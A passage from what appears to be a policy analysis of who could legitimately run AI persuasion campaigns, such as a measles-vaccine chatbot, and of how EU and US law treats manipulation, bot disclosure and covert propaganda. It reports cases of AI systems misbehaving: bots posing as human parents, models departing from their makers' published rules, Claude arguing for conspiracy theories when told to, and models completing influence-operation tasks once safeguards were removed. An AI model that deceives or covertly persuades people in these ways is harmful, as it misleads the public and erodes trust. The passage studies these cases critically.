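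Some of the damage would fall on people who had no part in the campaign. Once parents learn that one mother in the group was a chatbot, they have reason to doubt the others, including a real mother who has changed her mind about the vaccine. The Soufan Center warns that mistrust can spread until audiences stop believing any source, which some hostile states regard as a success in itself. A ministry's well-meant campaign could therefore help those states.

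A ministry that covertly persuaded parents would be deceiving people it answers to, and they can't object to a campaign or vote against it if they don't know about it. A defender of secrecy might cite the fake Prussian officer whom Britain put on the radio in 1941, since few people now think that deception was wrong, but it was aimed at the population of an enemy state in wartime.

In theory, a hidden campaign could still be justified if it would clearly work, nothing open could, and exposure was very unlikely or would do little harm. None of the covert campaigns described here came close to meeting those conditions. In the town with measles, the ministry would also have an obvious alternative, which is to openly pay a local nurse, or a parent who used to refuse the vaccine, to answer questions under their own name.

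## Who could run such an effort

No candidate combines a clear right to persuade the public with wide reach and broad trust. A health ministry has the best claim to run a vaccine campaign, but many of the parents it most needs to reach distrust it. Many of those parents already use AI companies' chatbots every day, but nobody has authorised the companies to change anyone's mind. The most defensible arrangement would have one body choose the message and another, which already has the audience, deliver it.

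### Governments

An elected government can claim to act for the public, and voters can remove it. It also has tax revenue and contact with almost everyone. In 2013 the Behavioural Insights Team, which the British government had set up three years earlier to apply ideas like those in *Nudge*, tested invitations to join the organ donor register on a web page that people saw after renewing their vehicle tax. The team randomly showed one of eight versions to each of more than a million visitors, an audience that a charity would have had to pay to reach. Among visitors who saw a plain request, 2.3% signed up. Among those who were asked whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one, 3.2% did, and the team estimated that using this version for a year would add about 96,000 donors.

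In 2014 the government turned the team into a company owned jointly by the Cabinet Office, the staff and the innovation charity Nesta, which bought the other shares in 2021. The company could work for other governments, but British freedom of information law no longer covered it, because the law applies only to companies that the public sector wholly owns. Moving persuasion work out of government can therefore make it harder for the public to see what is being done.

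Trust in a health agency can change with the government. In polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, the share of adults who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for reliable vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% two years later. Much of the fall was among Democrats, after a health secretary critical of vaccines took office. A chatbot with the agency's name on it would have lost credibility with Democrats even if its answers had stayed the same.

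A ministry also has its own interests. If it ordered too little vaccine, it would prefer that its chatbot not dwell on the shortage.

### International organisations

The World Health Organization (WHO) has an explicit mandate in its constitution to help develop "an informed public opinion among all peoples on matters of health". But citizens can't vote for its leaders, and it depends on money from governments and donors, who often decide what their contributions are for. Its members agreed a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than first proposed. The United States, long one of its largest funders, left in January 2026.

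In April 2024 WHO launched S.A.R.A.H., a chatbot with a humanlike face, to give advice on subjects such as stress, diet and quitting tobacco. *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024) reported that it soon gave wrong medical answers, such as describing an Alzheimer's drug as still in trials more than a year after American regulators had approved it. The chatbot used OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, according to SCMP's *AI-powered world health chatbot is flubbing some answers*. WHO had warned on its website that the answers might not always be accurate. An opinion piece in Healthcare IT News, *The WHO's unhealthy approach to artificial intelligence*, called the chatbot as much a product of hype as a tool for positive change.

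S.A.R.A.H. mostly gave advice and didn't try to argue people out of their beliefs. In *Using AI?*, Allison Shapira, who teaches persuasion at Harvard, suggests that WHO could go further and instantly turn one message about preventing disease into different arguments for millions of people, based on each person's profile. Shapira says this might save millions of lives, and also asks who would control such a system. WHO might not need the profiles, since personal data added little to persuasion in the large British study. It could let people type in their own worries instead, which would leave it with much less information to protect.

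### Charities and universities

A charity's mandate comes from its supporters and covers only its cause. This narrowness can be an advantage, because a cancer charity usually has no stake in who wins the next election. But charities need to show donors that their work succeeds. The ADL supported the trial in which a chatbot weakened antisemitic conspiracy beliefs, though university researchers ran it. In its description of the study for search engines, the ADL says the chatbot "increased favorability toward Jews". Rabb and colleagues claim this only for participants who started with an unfavourable view.

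The ADL publishes the study on a page that also invites visitors to join a campaign against Google, OpenAI and another company over hateful AI-generated videos. It is reasonable for an organisation to do both, but people who dislike the ADL's campaigning may refuse to talk to its chatbot. The ADL has critics on several sides. In 2024 Wikipedia's editors judged it a generally unreliable source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and in 2025 the director of the FBI cut the bureau's ties with it.

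Small charities also depend on suppliers they can't easily supervise. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after it gave dieting tips to people seeking help with eating disorders. Researchers had designed Tessa to follow a script, but the charity said the company running it had added generative AI without the charity's approval.

Universities have more expertise, and in a 2024 Pew survey, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. Costello, Pennycook and Rand have put a version of their chatbot on a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone can enter a conspiracy theory and argue about it. The site is very open about trying to persuade people, since its name reveals its aim. But people have to seek it out, and many visitors probably want to test the chatbot or show it to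 a friend who believes a theory. The site also has no control group, so researchers can't use it to measure how well the chatbot works for these visitors.

A university's mandate is to do research, which doesn't obviously extend to running a permanent campaign. Grants end, and an ethics committee's approval of an experiment on 1,000 volunteers doesn't cover a service for a million parents. Researchers also benefit when their own method works. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on the ADL-supported trial, so that trial isn't an independent test of their approach. A university could best serve the ministry by evaluating a chatbot that somebody else runs.

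### Social media platforms

Platforms can reach millions of people without asking anyone to click on an invitation. On the day of the 2010 American midterm elections, Facebook showed about 61 million users a reminder to vote, and most of them also saw pictures of friends who said they had voted. Researchers compared a sample of users with public voting records and estimated that the reminder led to about 340,000 extra votes, most of them through its effect on users' friends. The reminder favoured no party, but the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that a platform could show one only to likely supporters of its preferred candidate, and outsiders might never find out.

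X has tried an arrangement that gives the company less control. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers propose notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. Since July 2025 X has also let developers connect AI systems that write notes, but people still do the rating. The system looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the ratings:

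**rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

Suppose the average rating is 0.4, no rater is unusually generous, and the raters form two equal groups with viewpoints of +1 and −1. One note gets an average rating of 0.9 from the first group and 0.1 from the second. In the equation, this gives the note a viewpoint of 0.4 and a helpfulness of only 0.1. Another note gets 0.9 from both groups, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. X publishes a note when its helpfulness reaches about 0.4, so only the second note appears.

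An AI system can write any number of notes but cannot publish them. This model is attractive for other operators, but it is slow, and the large majority of proposed notes never appear. People on both sides can also agree on something false. And the model doesn't work for a private conversation, where nobody else sees the reply in time to rate it.

The platform's owner can still change the system. In February 2025, after notes contradicted claims about the Ukrainian president's popularity, X's owner Elon Musk said that governments and traditional media were gaming Community Notes and that he would fix it. A month earlier, Meta had announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme. Platforms also earn money from attention, and a false rumour can hold attention longer than its correction does.

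### What OpenAI allows

AI companies have the models, the money and the daily users, and they influence opinion even without running a campaign. They can't fully avoid this, since Hewitt and colleagues found that models moved people's opinions without being told to persuade. The companies' rules therefore matter a great deal, both for how their assistants behave by default and for what customers can make the assistants do.

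OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave and ranks the instructions they receive. The "root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the models, instructions from users, and guidelines that the context can override.

OpenAI doesn't want its assistant to steer users towards any agenda of its own, including by selectively emphasising facts or leaving out viewpoints. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should normally describe the laws and the range of opinion without taking a side. If asked whether the Earth is flat, it should rely on the evidence. It may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it shouldn't "try to persuade the user". Taken literally, this means that ChatGPT should not do by default what Costello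 and colleagues' chatbot did.

However, a developer can change the model's default of objectivity. The ministry could build a chatbot on an OpenAI model and instruct it to argue that the measles vaccine is safe. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it doesn't want third parties to introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming informed opinions.

One root rule prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. OpenAI illustrates it with a 41-year-old father of two daughters who plans to vote for one candidate and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should give him general arguments for the other candidate but not tailor them to him. Otherwise, anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. But an honest user who wants a proper argument gets a weaker one. The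 summaries of later revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, up to August 2026, list no change to this rule.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, separately ban customers from using its models for manipulation, deception, political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Customers may not build public chatbots for this purpose or write separate messages for different groups of voters, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out. They may use the models to help someone draft a speech. OpenAI says it imposes these restrictions because the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI. A chatbot like the one that texted Wisconsin voters about Chris Taylor would break these rules if it ran on an OpenAI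 model.

The ministry's vaccine chatbot would not be campaigning under this definition. But if the school rule went to a referendum, the chatbot could no longer argue for it. The definition leaves a gap, because a government could promote a contested policy for years without naming a party or holding a vote. If the chatbot gave parents individual advice that requires a licence, the ministry would also need to involve a licensed professional.

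OpenAI may grant exceptions to selected partners for uses it considers beneficial to society. This could help a public health campaign, but it would let a company decide which causes deserve an exception. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) rules out political advertisements in ChatGPT during the current election cycle but leaves open what happens afterwards.

### What Anthropic allows

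Anthropic's rules for its model Claude depend more on whether anyone is being deceived than on whether a subject is political. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Appeals to emotion are acceptable if they are accurate and relevant. The rules prohibit both lying and paltering, which means creating false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". Anthropic explains that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

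Anthropic also gives Claude a test much like the publicity condition. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out, it should treat this as a sign of manipulation. Claude should also express only as much confidence as the evidence supports, even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. That would have helped parents who asked about peanuts in 2003, but a ministry might not want a chatbot that contradicts its advice.

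By default, Claude should offer balanced perspectives on controversial subjects and not volunteer political opinions. Customers can turn off the balance, and Anthropic gives the example of a service that provides one-sided arguments for debate practice. People practising for a debate know they are getting one side, so the example fits an open campaign better than a covert one. Customers can't have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or give users false information that could deceive them.

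Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans fake personas and hidden sponsorship of messages meant to influence public opinion. It also prohibits filling the web with supposedly independent sources for AI systems to find. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such policies, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. Under these rules, the ministry could not use Claude to pose as a mother in a parents' group. The ministry's own chatbot would have to tell parents that it was an AI, though Anthropic has no general rule requiring it to state its aim.

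Under Anthropic's policy, a vaccine chatbot could explain how often fever-related seizures follow the measles vaccine, because that counts as general information. But if a parent described a child's reaction to the first dose and asked whether to go ahead with the second, a qualified person would have to review the answer before the parent saw it. The ministry would need nurses on call, which would cost more than the AI.

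Anthropic allows open political campaigning that OpenAI would not. In tests reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic treated writing campaign content as a legitimate request that Claude should fulfil. Like OpenAI, it can relax its rules for some customers, including by agreeing different restrictions with governments. The public might therefore know the general rules but not which ones apply to its own government.

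### Whether the models follow the rules

Models don't always follow the rules their makers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six companies did so. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average, 84%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Both models are now old, and OpenAI has since released its own test suite for its Model Spec.

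In more recent tests, from April 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 models responded appropriately to nearly all of 600 single requests about elections, half of them harmful. In longer simulated conversations, where someone tried step by step to build an influence operation, the models responded inappropriately 6% to 10% of the time. Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run such an operation without human help. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half without them. Anthropic thinks a real operation would still need substantial human direction.

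The company designed these tests itself, so independent results deserve more weight. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always argued for a conspiracy theory when told to, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against creating false beliefs.

Other objections to the companies' position would apply even if their models behaved perfectly. Anthropic compares Claude to a conscientious professional, but Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* points out that a professional can lose a licence or face liability for a bad decision, and Claude can't. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that Anthropic doesn't specify who may change the constitution or who must approve a change. It would be too early to make the constitution hard to amend, as thezvi also argues, but users can't easily rely on a promise that the company can rewrite.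 OpenAI revised its Model Spec in September 2025 partly in response to public input, but the company still decided which suggestions to accept.

A company will find it hardest to stay neutral when its own interests are at stake. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes an article that raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers investigating the company or users comparing it with competitors. The same question arises for AI regulation. OpenAI's president has funded a political group that opposes strict rules for AI, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that wants more of them, and both companies' assistants answer questions about such laws. Even without biased instructions, training could unintentionally lead each assistant to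 favour its company's outlook.

### When owners and states change the answers

Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI, shows how quickly an owner can change what a model tells people. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it started publishing them. Shapira asks what would stop "one rogue employee" from changing a model's values, and xAI's existing checks had failed to do so.

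Other changes had the owner's support. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. The same month, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and Grok soon posted praise for Hitler. The company apologised and withdrew the instruction. *The New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right by that month.

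This analysis measured Grok's answers, not its users' opinions, so we don't know how many people Grok persuaded. It does show that a chatbot's political answers can change from one day to the next because its owner disliked them. People noticed the changes to Grok because it posts in public and sometimes behaved absurdly. A small, competent change to private conversations would be much harder to notice.

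In China, the state sets limits on what AI services can say. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines state power or national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Technical requirements published in 2024 told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Companies also had to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95% of those. A third set contained questions the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and it could refuse no more than 5% of them. This last limit matters because a model that refused every political question would be useless for spreading the approved view.

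China's rules are at least public, but citizens can't vote out the government that wrote them. The rules can also affect people in other countries, where users found that DeepSeek's assistant would not answer questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A ministry that downloaded a Chinese model would need to check what it leaves out, particularly about China's record on health.

The American government has used its position as a customer to put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", as part of a campaign against what he calls "woke AI". Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic drew attention to Claude's political even-handedness as that campaign intensified. Anthropic may have pursued this reasonable aim anyway. But when a government both decides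 what counts as neutral and buys the product, companies have a reason to adjust the version everyone else uses.

### Why the operator with the most reach may have the least legitimacy

The candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Operator | Mandate | Money | Audience | Trust | Main conflict of interest | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | From voters | Taxes | Clinics, schools, official websites | Depends on who governs | Wants good figures | UK organ donor trial |
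| WHO | From member states | Governments and donors | Mostly through others | Varies by country | Needs its funders | S.A.R.A.H. |
| Charity | From supporters, for one cause | Donations | Supporters and local contacts | High among supporters | Must show success | ADL-supported trial |
| University | To do research | Grants | Volunteers | Fairly high | Wants its method to work | DebunkBot |
| Platform | None | Advertising | Most of its users | Depends partly on the owner | Profits from attention | AI-written notes on X |
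| AI company | None | Investors and customers | Daily users | Low | Its products and its regulation | Grok's changing answers |

AI companies and platforms have the largest audiences because people use their products for everyday tasks. Someone asks an assistant for help with a recipe or a letter to the landlord, and the assistant also influences their opinions as it helps. A parent who opens a health ministry's vaccine chatbot knows roughly what it is for and can be cautious, but may not be as cautious with the assistant that fixed their spreadsheet an hour ago. In a 2025 Gallup survey, only 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, but people can use a product every day without trusting the company that makes it.

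In its constitution, Anthropic assesses whether power is legitimate by asking whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether others can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. An AI company that built a better product gained its users fairly, but they chose an assistant, which doesn't authorise the company to change their politics. Users who dislike the company's influence can leave, but only if they notice it. A ministry has to face an opposition, the courts and an election even if only a minority dislikes its chatbot.

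Supporters of a more active role for companies rightly point out that an assistant also affects what a user believes when it says nothing about a false vaccine claim the user repeats, and that its silence could lead to deaths. This justifies giving accurate answers, including unwelcome ones, but not choosing a national vaccination target and shaping ordinary conversations to meet it. In that case the company, rather than the user, raises the subject and sets the goal. An assistant should tell a parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism that they don't, but it shouldn't bring up vaccination with a parent who asks for a dinner recipe.

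### Sharing the work

Election information is a modest example of combining a company's reach with another organisation's authority. When Americans ask ChatGPT how to register or where to vote, it can show information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that compiles it with state and local election officials. OpenAI also has the assistant link to official sources. Anthropic sends users who ask Claude such questions to TurboVote, which Democracy Works also runs. A health ministry could supply clinic addresses, opening hours and vaccine schedules in the same way. This would help willing parents, who gained most in the Chinese HPV trial, but it would change few firmly held beliefs. If several companies relied on one supplier, its mistakes would also appear in all their assistants.

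Persuasion would need a stronger separation of powers. An independent public body could run the chatbot on a model rented from a company, with a mandate from parliament and a scientific panel to approve the claims. Clinics and schools would invite parents to use it. Ireland has a precedent for such a body. After its Supreme Court stopped the government from spending public money on one side of a referendum, parliament created a commission in 1998 to explain referendum questions to voters. At first the commission also had to set out the arguments for and against, but parliament removed this duty in 2001, which shows that politicians can still change the job of an independent body they created.

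The arrangement would remove one conflict of interest, because the AI company would have no say over the goal. But the company could still change the chatbot's behaviour by updating the model. The contract should keep the model version fixed, require notice of any change, and bar the company from using parents' conversations for advertising or training. It should also give the public body time to move to another supplier if the company changes its usage policy. A downloadable model would give the body more control, since nobody else could update it, but the body would need its own engineers and safeguards.

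Parents may also judge the chatbot by its supplier. Anthropic has a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, and Bill Gates features in many conspiracy theories about vaccines. Some parents would treat that connection as proof of a plot, even if the foundation had little to do with the chatbot. The public body should still disclose the supplier, because parents who found out later would have more reason to be suspicious.

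The main danger in sharing the work is that nobody is accountable for the result. If the chatbot gave a parent dangerous advice, the ministry could blame the panel, the panel could blame the company, and the company could point to its terms of service. The law that sets up the campaign should make the independent body the operator, require that body's name to appear on every conversation, and give it enough money and staff to correct mistakes without asking the ministry first.

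## What the law allows

In the European Union, the United States and Britain, a health ministry can lawfully run a chatbot that openly argues for a vaccine. Much covert persuasion is lawful too, especially in the US. The EU now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but neither the EU nor the US has a general rule that operators must disclose which beliefs a chatbot is designed to promote. The strictest rules concern elections, personal data and how US federal agencies spend public money.

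Three hypothetical campaigns help to test these rules. A health agency runs a labelled chatbot that argues for the measles vaccine. A charity sends undisclosed bots into a parents' forum to make the same case. An AI company tunes its general-purpose assistant to favour a cause it believes in, without telling users.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans nine uses of AI, listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. One is harmful manipulation and deception, which Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited since February 2025. The ban covers organisations that use a system as well as companies that supply it. It applies only if the system uses a manipulative technique, the technique distorts people's behaviour, and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

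The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cover these elements in detail. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how regulators are likely to read the law.

Article 5(1)(a) names three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques exploit people's biases or weaknesses, for example with background sounds that make them anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A bot that posed as a mother in a parents' forum could count as deceptive even if everything it said about vaccines were true, because the guidelines treat impersonation as deception.

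The ban covers unintended manipulation too, such as by a system that learned to manipulate because its training rewarded whatever worked. Any operator that rewards a model only for changing beliefs runs this risk. The Commission is more lenient about models that get facts wrong by accident, if the supplier warns users and builds in safeguards. But this leniency doesn't extend to sensitive areas where errors could do serious harm, such as health, education and elections, so a vaccine chatbot can't count on it.

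The technique must also aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and a minor influence isn't enough. The Commission draws on EU consumer law to interpret this condition. Under that law, regulators usually consider how an average person would react, and the EU's Court of Justice has found that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. Using true statements to mislead people about a vaccine's side effects could therefore meet this condition.

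Finally, the harm must be significant, though it can fall on someone other than the person deceived. It can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the ban requires outcome harm as well as process harm.

This last condition leaves most well-meant deception outside the ban. The Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Users may suffer some stress and discomfort, but the benefit to their health outweighs it, so the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm. A bot that tricked parents into vaccinating healthy children would probably be allowed for the same reason.

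However, it would escape the ban because it was harmless, not because its operator meant well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. Suppose the bot, still posing as a mother, told the parent of a child whose immune system had been weakened by cancer treatment that its own son had been fine after the measles vaccine. The vaccine contains a live virus and can be dangerous for such a child. An operator that talks to thousands of parents should expect some of them to have children at risk, so a regulator could reasonably say that the operator should have foreseen the harm.

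It is less clear whether the wider damage from a covert campaign would count. If the campaign were exposed and other parents lost trust in vaccines because of it, children could fall ill. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider indirect and systemic effects, but the law still requires a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm. That link would be hard to prove when the parent never spoke to the bot.

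Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a ministry in some countries may risk only an order to stop. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the prohibitions would begin in August 2026. It is too early to know how strict regulators will be.

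The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion, in which the operator explains the system's objectives, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to decide. An open campaign comes close to this. But an operator doesn't break Article 5(1)(a) just by falling short of the description, so a good deal of covert persuasion falls outside the Act's bans even though the Commission doesn't recommend it.

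### Labels, elections and personal data in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, closes part of this gap. Unless it is obvious that a chatbot is an AI, its supplier must design it so that people are told this clearly, no later than their first interaction. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a public authority that develops a chatbot and runs it under its own name counts as the supplier, so the duty would fall on the ministry.

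Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that an AI wrote it. This doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For example, a charity that takes editorial responsibility could have a model draft an article about measles and publish it without a label once a staff member has checked it. *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (Feleppa, 2026) reports fines of up to €15 million for breaking Article 50.

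Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, but not that it is intended to persuade them. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both disclosures, only the disclosure of intent clearly reduced persuasion. They suggest that lawmakers look to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require more disclosure. They also warn that an operator could misstate its purpose, so they want any disclosure of intent to be binding and open to audit.

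EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. It covers advertising about elections and referendums, as well as messages designed to influence legislation. Official information from a public authority is exempt unless it is designed to influence a vote or a law. A ministry could therefore spread facts about the measles vaccine without following these rules, but it probably could not use the exemption to campaign for a school vaccination rule while parliament was debating it.

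In the EU, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements must collect the data from the person concerned and get their explicit consent to this use. Even then, advertisers may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or political opinions. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, saying the rules were unworkable. Meta also stopped carrying advertisements about social issues, so a charity might have trouble promoting even an open chatbot on Facebook there.

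Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots. But the regulation defines political advertising as spreading a political message "by any means", so a court might apply it to a chatbot that a party pays to put in front of voters. Under the AI Act, systems intended to influence how people vote are high-risk. Their suppliers will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, but the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027.

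Data protection law limits every campaign, political or not, that holds personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about health, political opinions, and religious or philosophical beliefs. To use such data, an operator needs explicit consent or a specific exception, such as a law that authorises the work for public health. Data from which sensitive information can be inferred can also get this protection. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, that a partner's name was sensitive data because it could reveal someone's sexual orientation.

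A ministry that used parents' purchases or social media posts to score how likely they were to refuse vaccines would probably be handling sensitive data and would struggle to justify it. It would lose little by not scoring them, because personal data added almost nothing to persuasion in the large British study. Even without scoring, the ministry would receive sensitive data, because parents will tell a chatbot about a son's seizures or their church's teaching. It would have to explain what it does with these details, keep no more than it needs and not use them for an incompatible purpose, such as deciding which families to fine.

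### What the US Constitution protects

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government, not private speakers, and it protects arguments about politics and public health very strongly. It also protects some anonymous speech and some lies. In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld the right of Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman, to hand out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In 2012 it struck down a law under which a man had been convicted of falsely claiming to have received the Medal of Honor.

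The government can still punish fraud, which includes lying to get people's money, and courts have upheld laws requiring election advertisements to name their sponsors. But a broad American version of Article 5(1)(a) would face a serious constitutional challenge, particularly if it covered deception about political or scientific questions.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech in this sense. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. The parties later agreed to settle. A company that instructs its model to argue for a particular view has a better claim to protection, because people at the company chose the message. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that social media platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to show, but it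 left open whether this is true when an algorithm merely responds to users' behaviour.

The government also has a right to speak, and it doesn't have to give equal time to its critics. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld a federal programme that made cattle producers pay for advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Many of the ads credited "America's Beef Producers" and did not mention the government. The majority held that the programme was government speech whether or not the audience realised it. Justice David Souter argued in dissent that the government should have to identify itself to rely on this right, because voters can't hold it responsible for a message they don't know is its own.

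The Constitution lets a health agency argue one-sidedly for a vaccine and doesn't clearly stop it from hiding that it is the source of the message. It does stop officials from coercing others. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a New York regulator could not threaten insurers to make them cut ties with the National Rifle Association because of its gun advocacy. An official may therefore ask an AI company to have its assistant recommend vaccination, but may not threaten to punish the company if it refuses.

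### The ban on covert propaganda

Congress has used its control of federal agencies' money to limit what they can hide. Its annual spending laws prohibit the use of federal funds for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" that Congress has not authorised. The laws don't define these terms, so much of the detail comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

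The closest precedent for a bot campaign is the Government Accountability Office's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015). In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was promoting a proposed rule defining which streams and wetlands federal law protects. The agency used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message on many supporters' social media accounts at the same time. The EPA's message began, "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it". It went out on 980 accounts and may have reached 1.8 million people.

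The supporters knew that the EPA had written the message, but their friends did not, so GAO found that the agency had engaged in covert propaganda. The EPA objected that the message named it and linked to its website. GAO replied that neither detail identified the author, and that phrases such as "I support EPA's efforts" suggested that someone else had written the message.

A similar EPA campaign at the time was lawful. It offered people ready-made tweets correcting what the agency considered myths about the rule, and each tweet ended with the agency's account name. Agencies have wide freedom to explain and defend their policies, so GAO also accepted posts that praised the rule, as long as readers could tell where they came from.

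A federal health agency whose bots posed as parents would have a weaker defence than the EPA, because Thunderclap at least used real people who had agreed to post. A chatbot openly run by the agency could also break the rule if it drafted a post about the vaccine for a parent to share and the parent's friends couldn't see that the agency had written it, as happened with the EPA's message. The agency could avoid this by including its name in the draft.

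GAO's earlier decisions give some guidance on allies. The Education Department broke the rule when it hired a commentator to praise an education law without disclosing it, even though he believed in the law. The Defense Department did not break the rule when it gave retired officers talking points and organised trips for them, because it didn't engage them to deliver a set message. A health agency can therefore brief doctors privately, but if it pays them to argue for the vaccine, it should make sure their audience knows.

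The EPA also broke a separate ban on using federal money to urge the public to lobby Congress. While bills to block the rule were pending, an EPA official's blog post linked to two environmental groups' web pages with buttons for urging Congress to defend clean-water protections. GAO held the agency responsible for the appeals because it had chosen the links. A chatbot that searched the web and recommended pages about vaccine policy could link to similar appeals by accident, so an agency running one should restrict its links to pages that staff have checked.

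These bans are weakly enforced. GAO told the EPA to calculate and report the cost of the illegal activity, but GAO can't punish an agency. When EPA (2016) replied the following September, it still called the violations "alleged". Justice Department lawyers also read the ban more narrowly in 2005, telling agencies that it did not cover purely informational material, even if the source was hidden. A federal agency that secretly spread only plain facts about measles could cite that advice. The ban also doesn't cover state health departments or charities that spend their own money.

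The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 set up American information programmes for foreign audiences, and Congress later barred the government from distributing the same material at home. A law that took effect in 2013 relaxed this restriction. Americans can now get the material on request, but the State Department and the agency that oversees Voice of America still may not use their programme funds to influence American public opinion. This ban covers only those two bodies, but separate statutes restrict domestic propaganda by the Pentagon and prohibit covert action intended to influence public opinion in the US. All of these laws concern audiences in the US, so they did not protect people in the Philippines from the Pentagon's fake accounts.

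### American rules on bots, calls and texts

No general federal law requires chatbots to identify themselves, and most state laws on the subject concern business. California's bot law, in force since 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot does not break this law. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI if a customer clearly asks, and Maine requires them to disclose it when a reasonable customer might think the chatbot is human. California and New York also have disclosure rules for companion chatbots.

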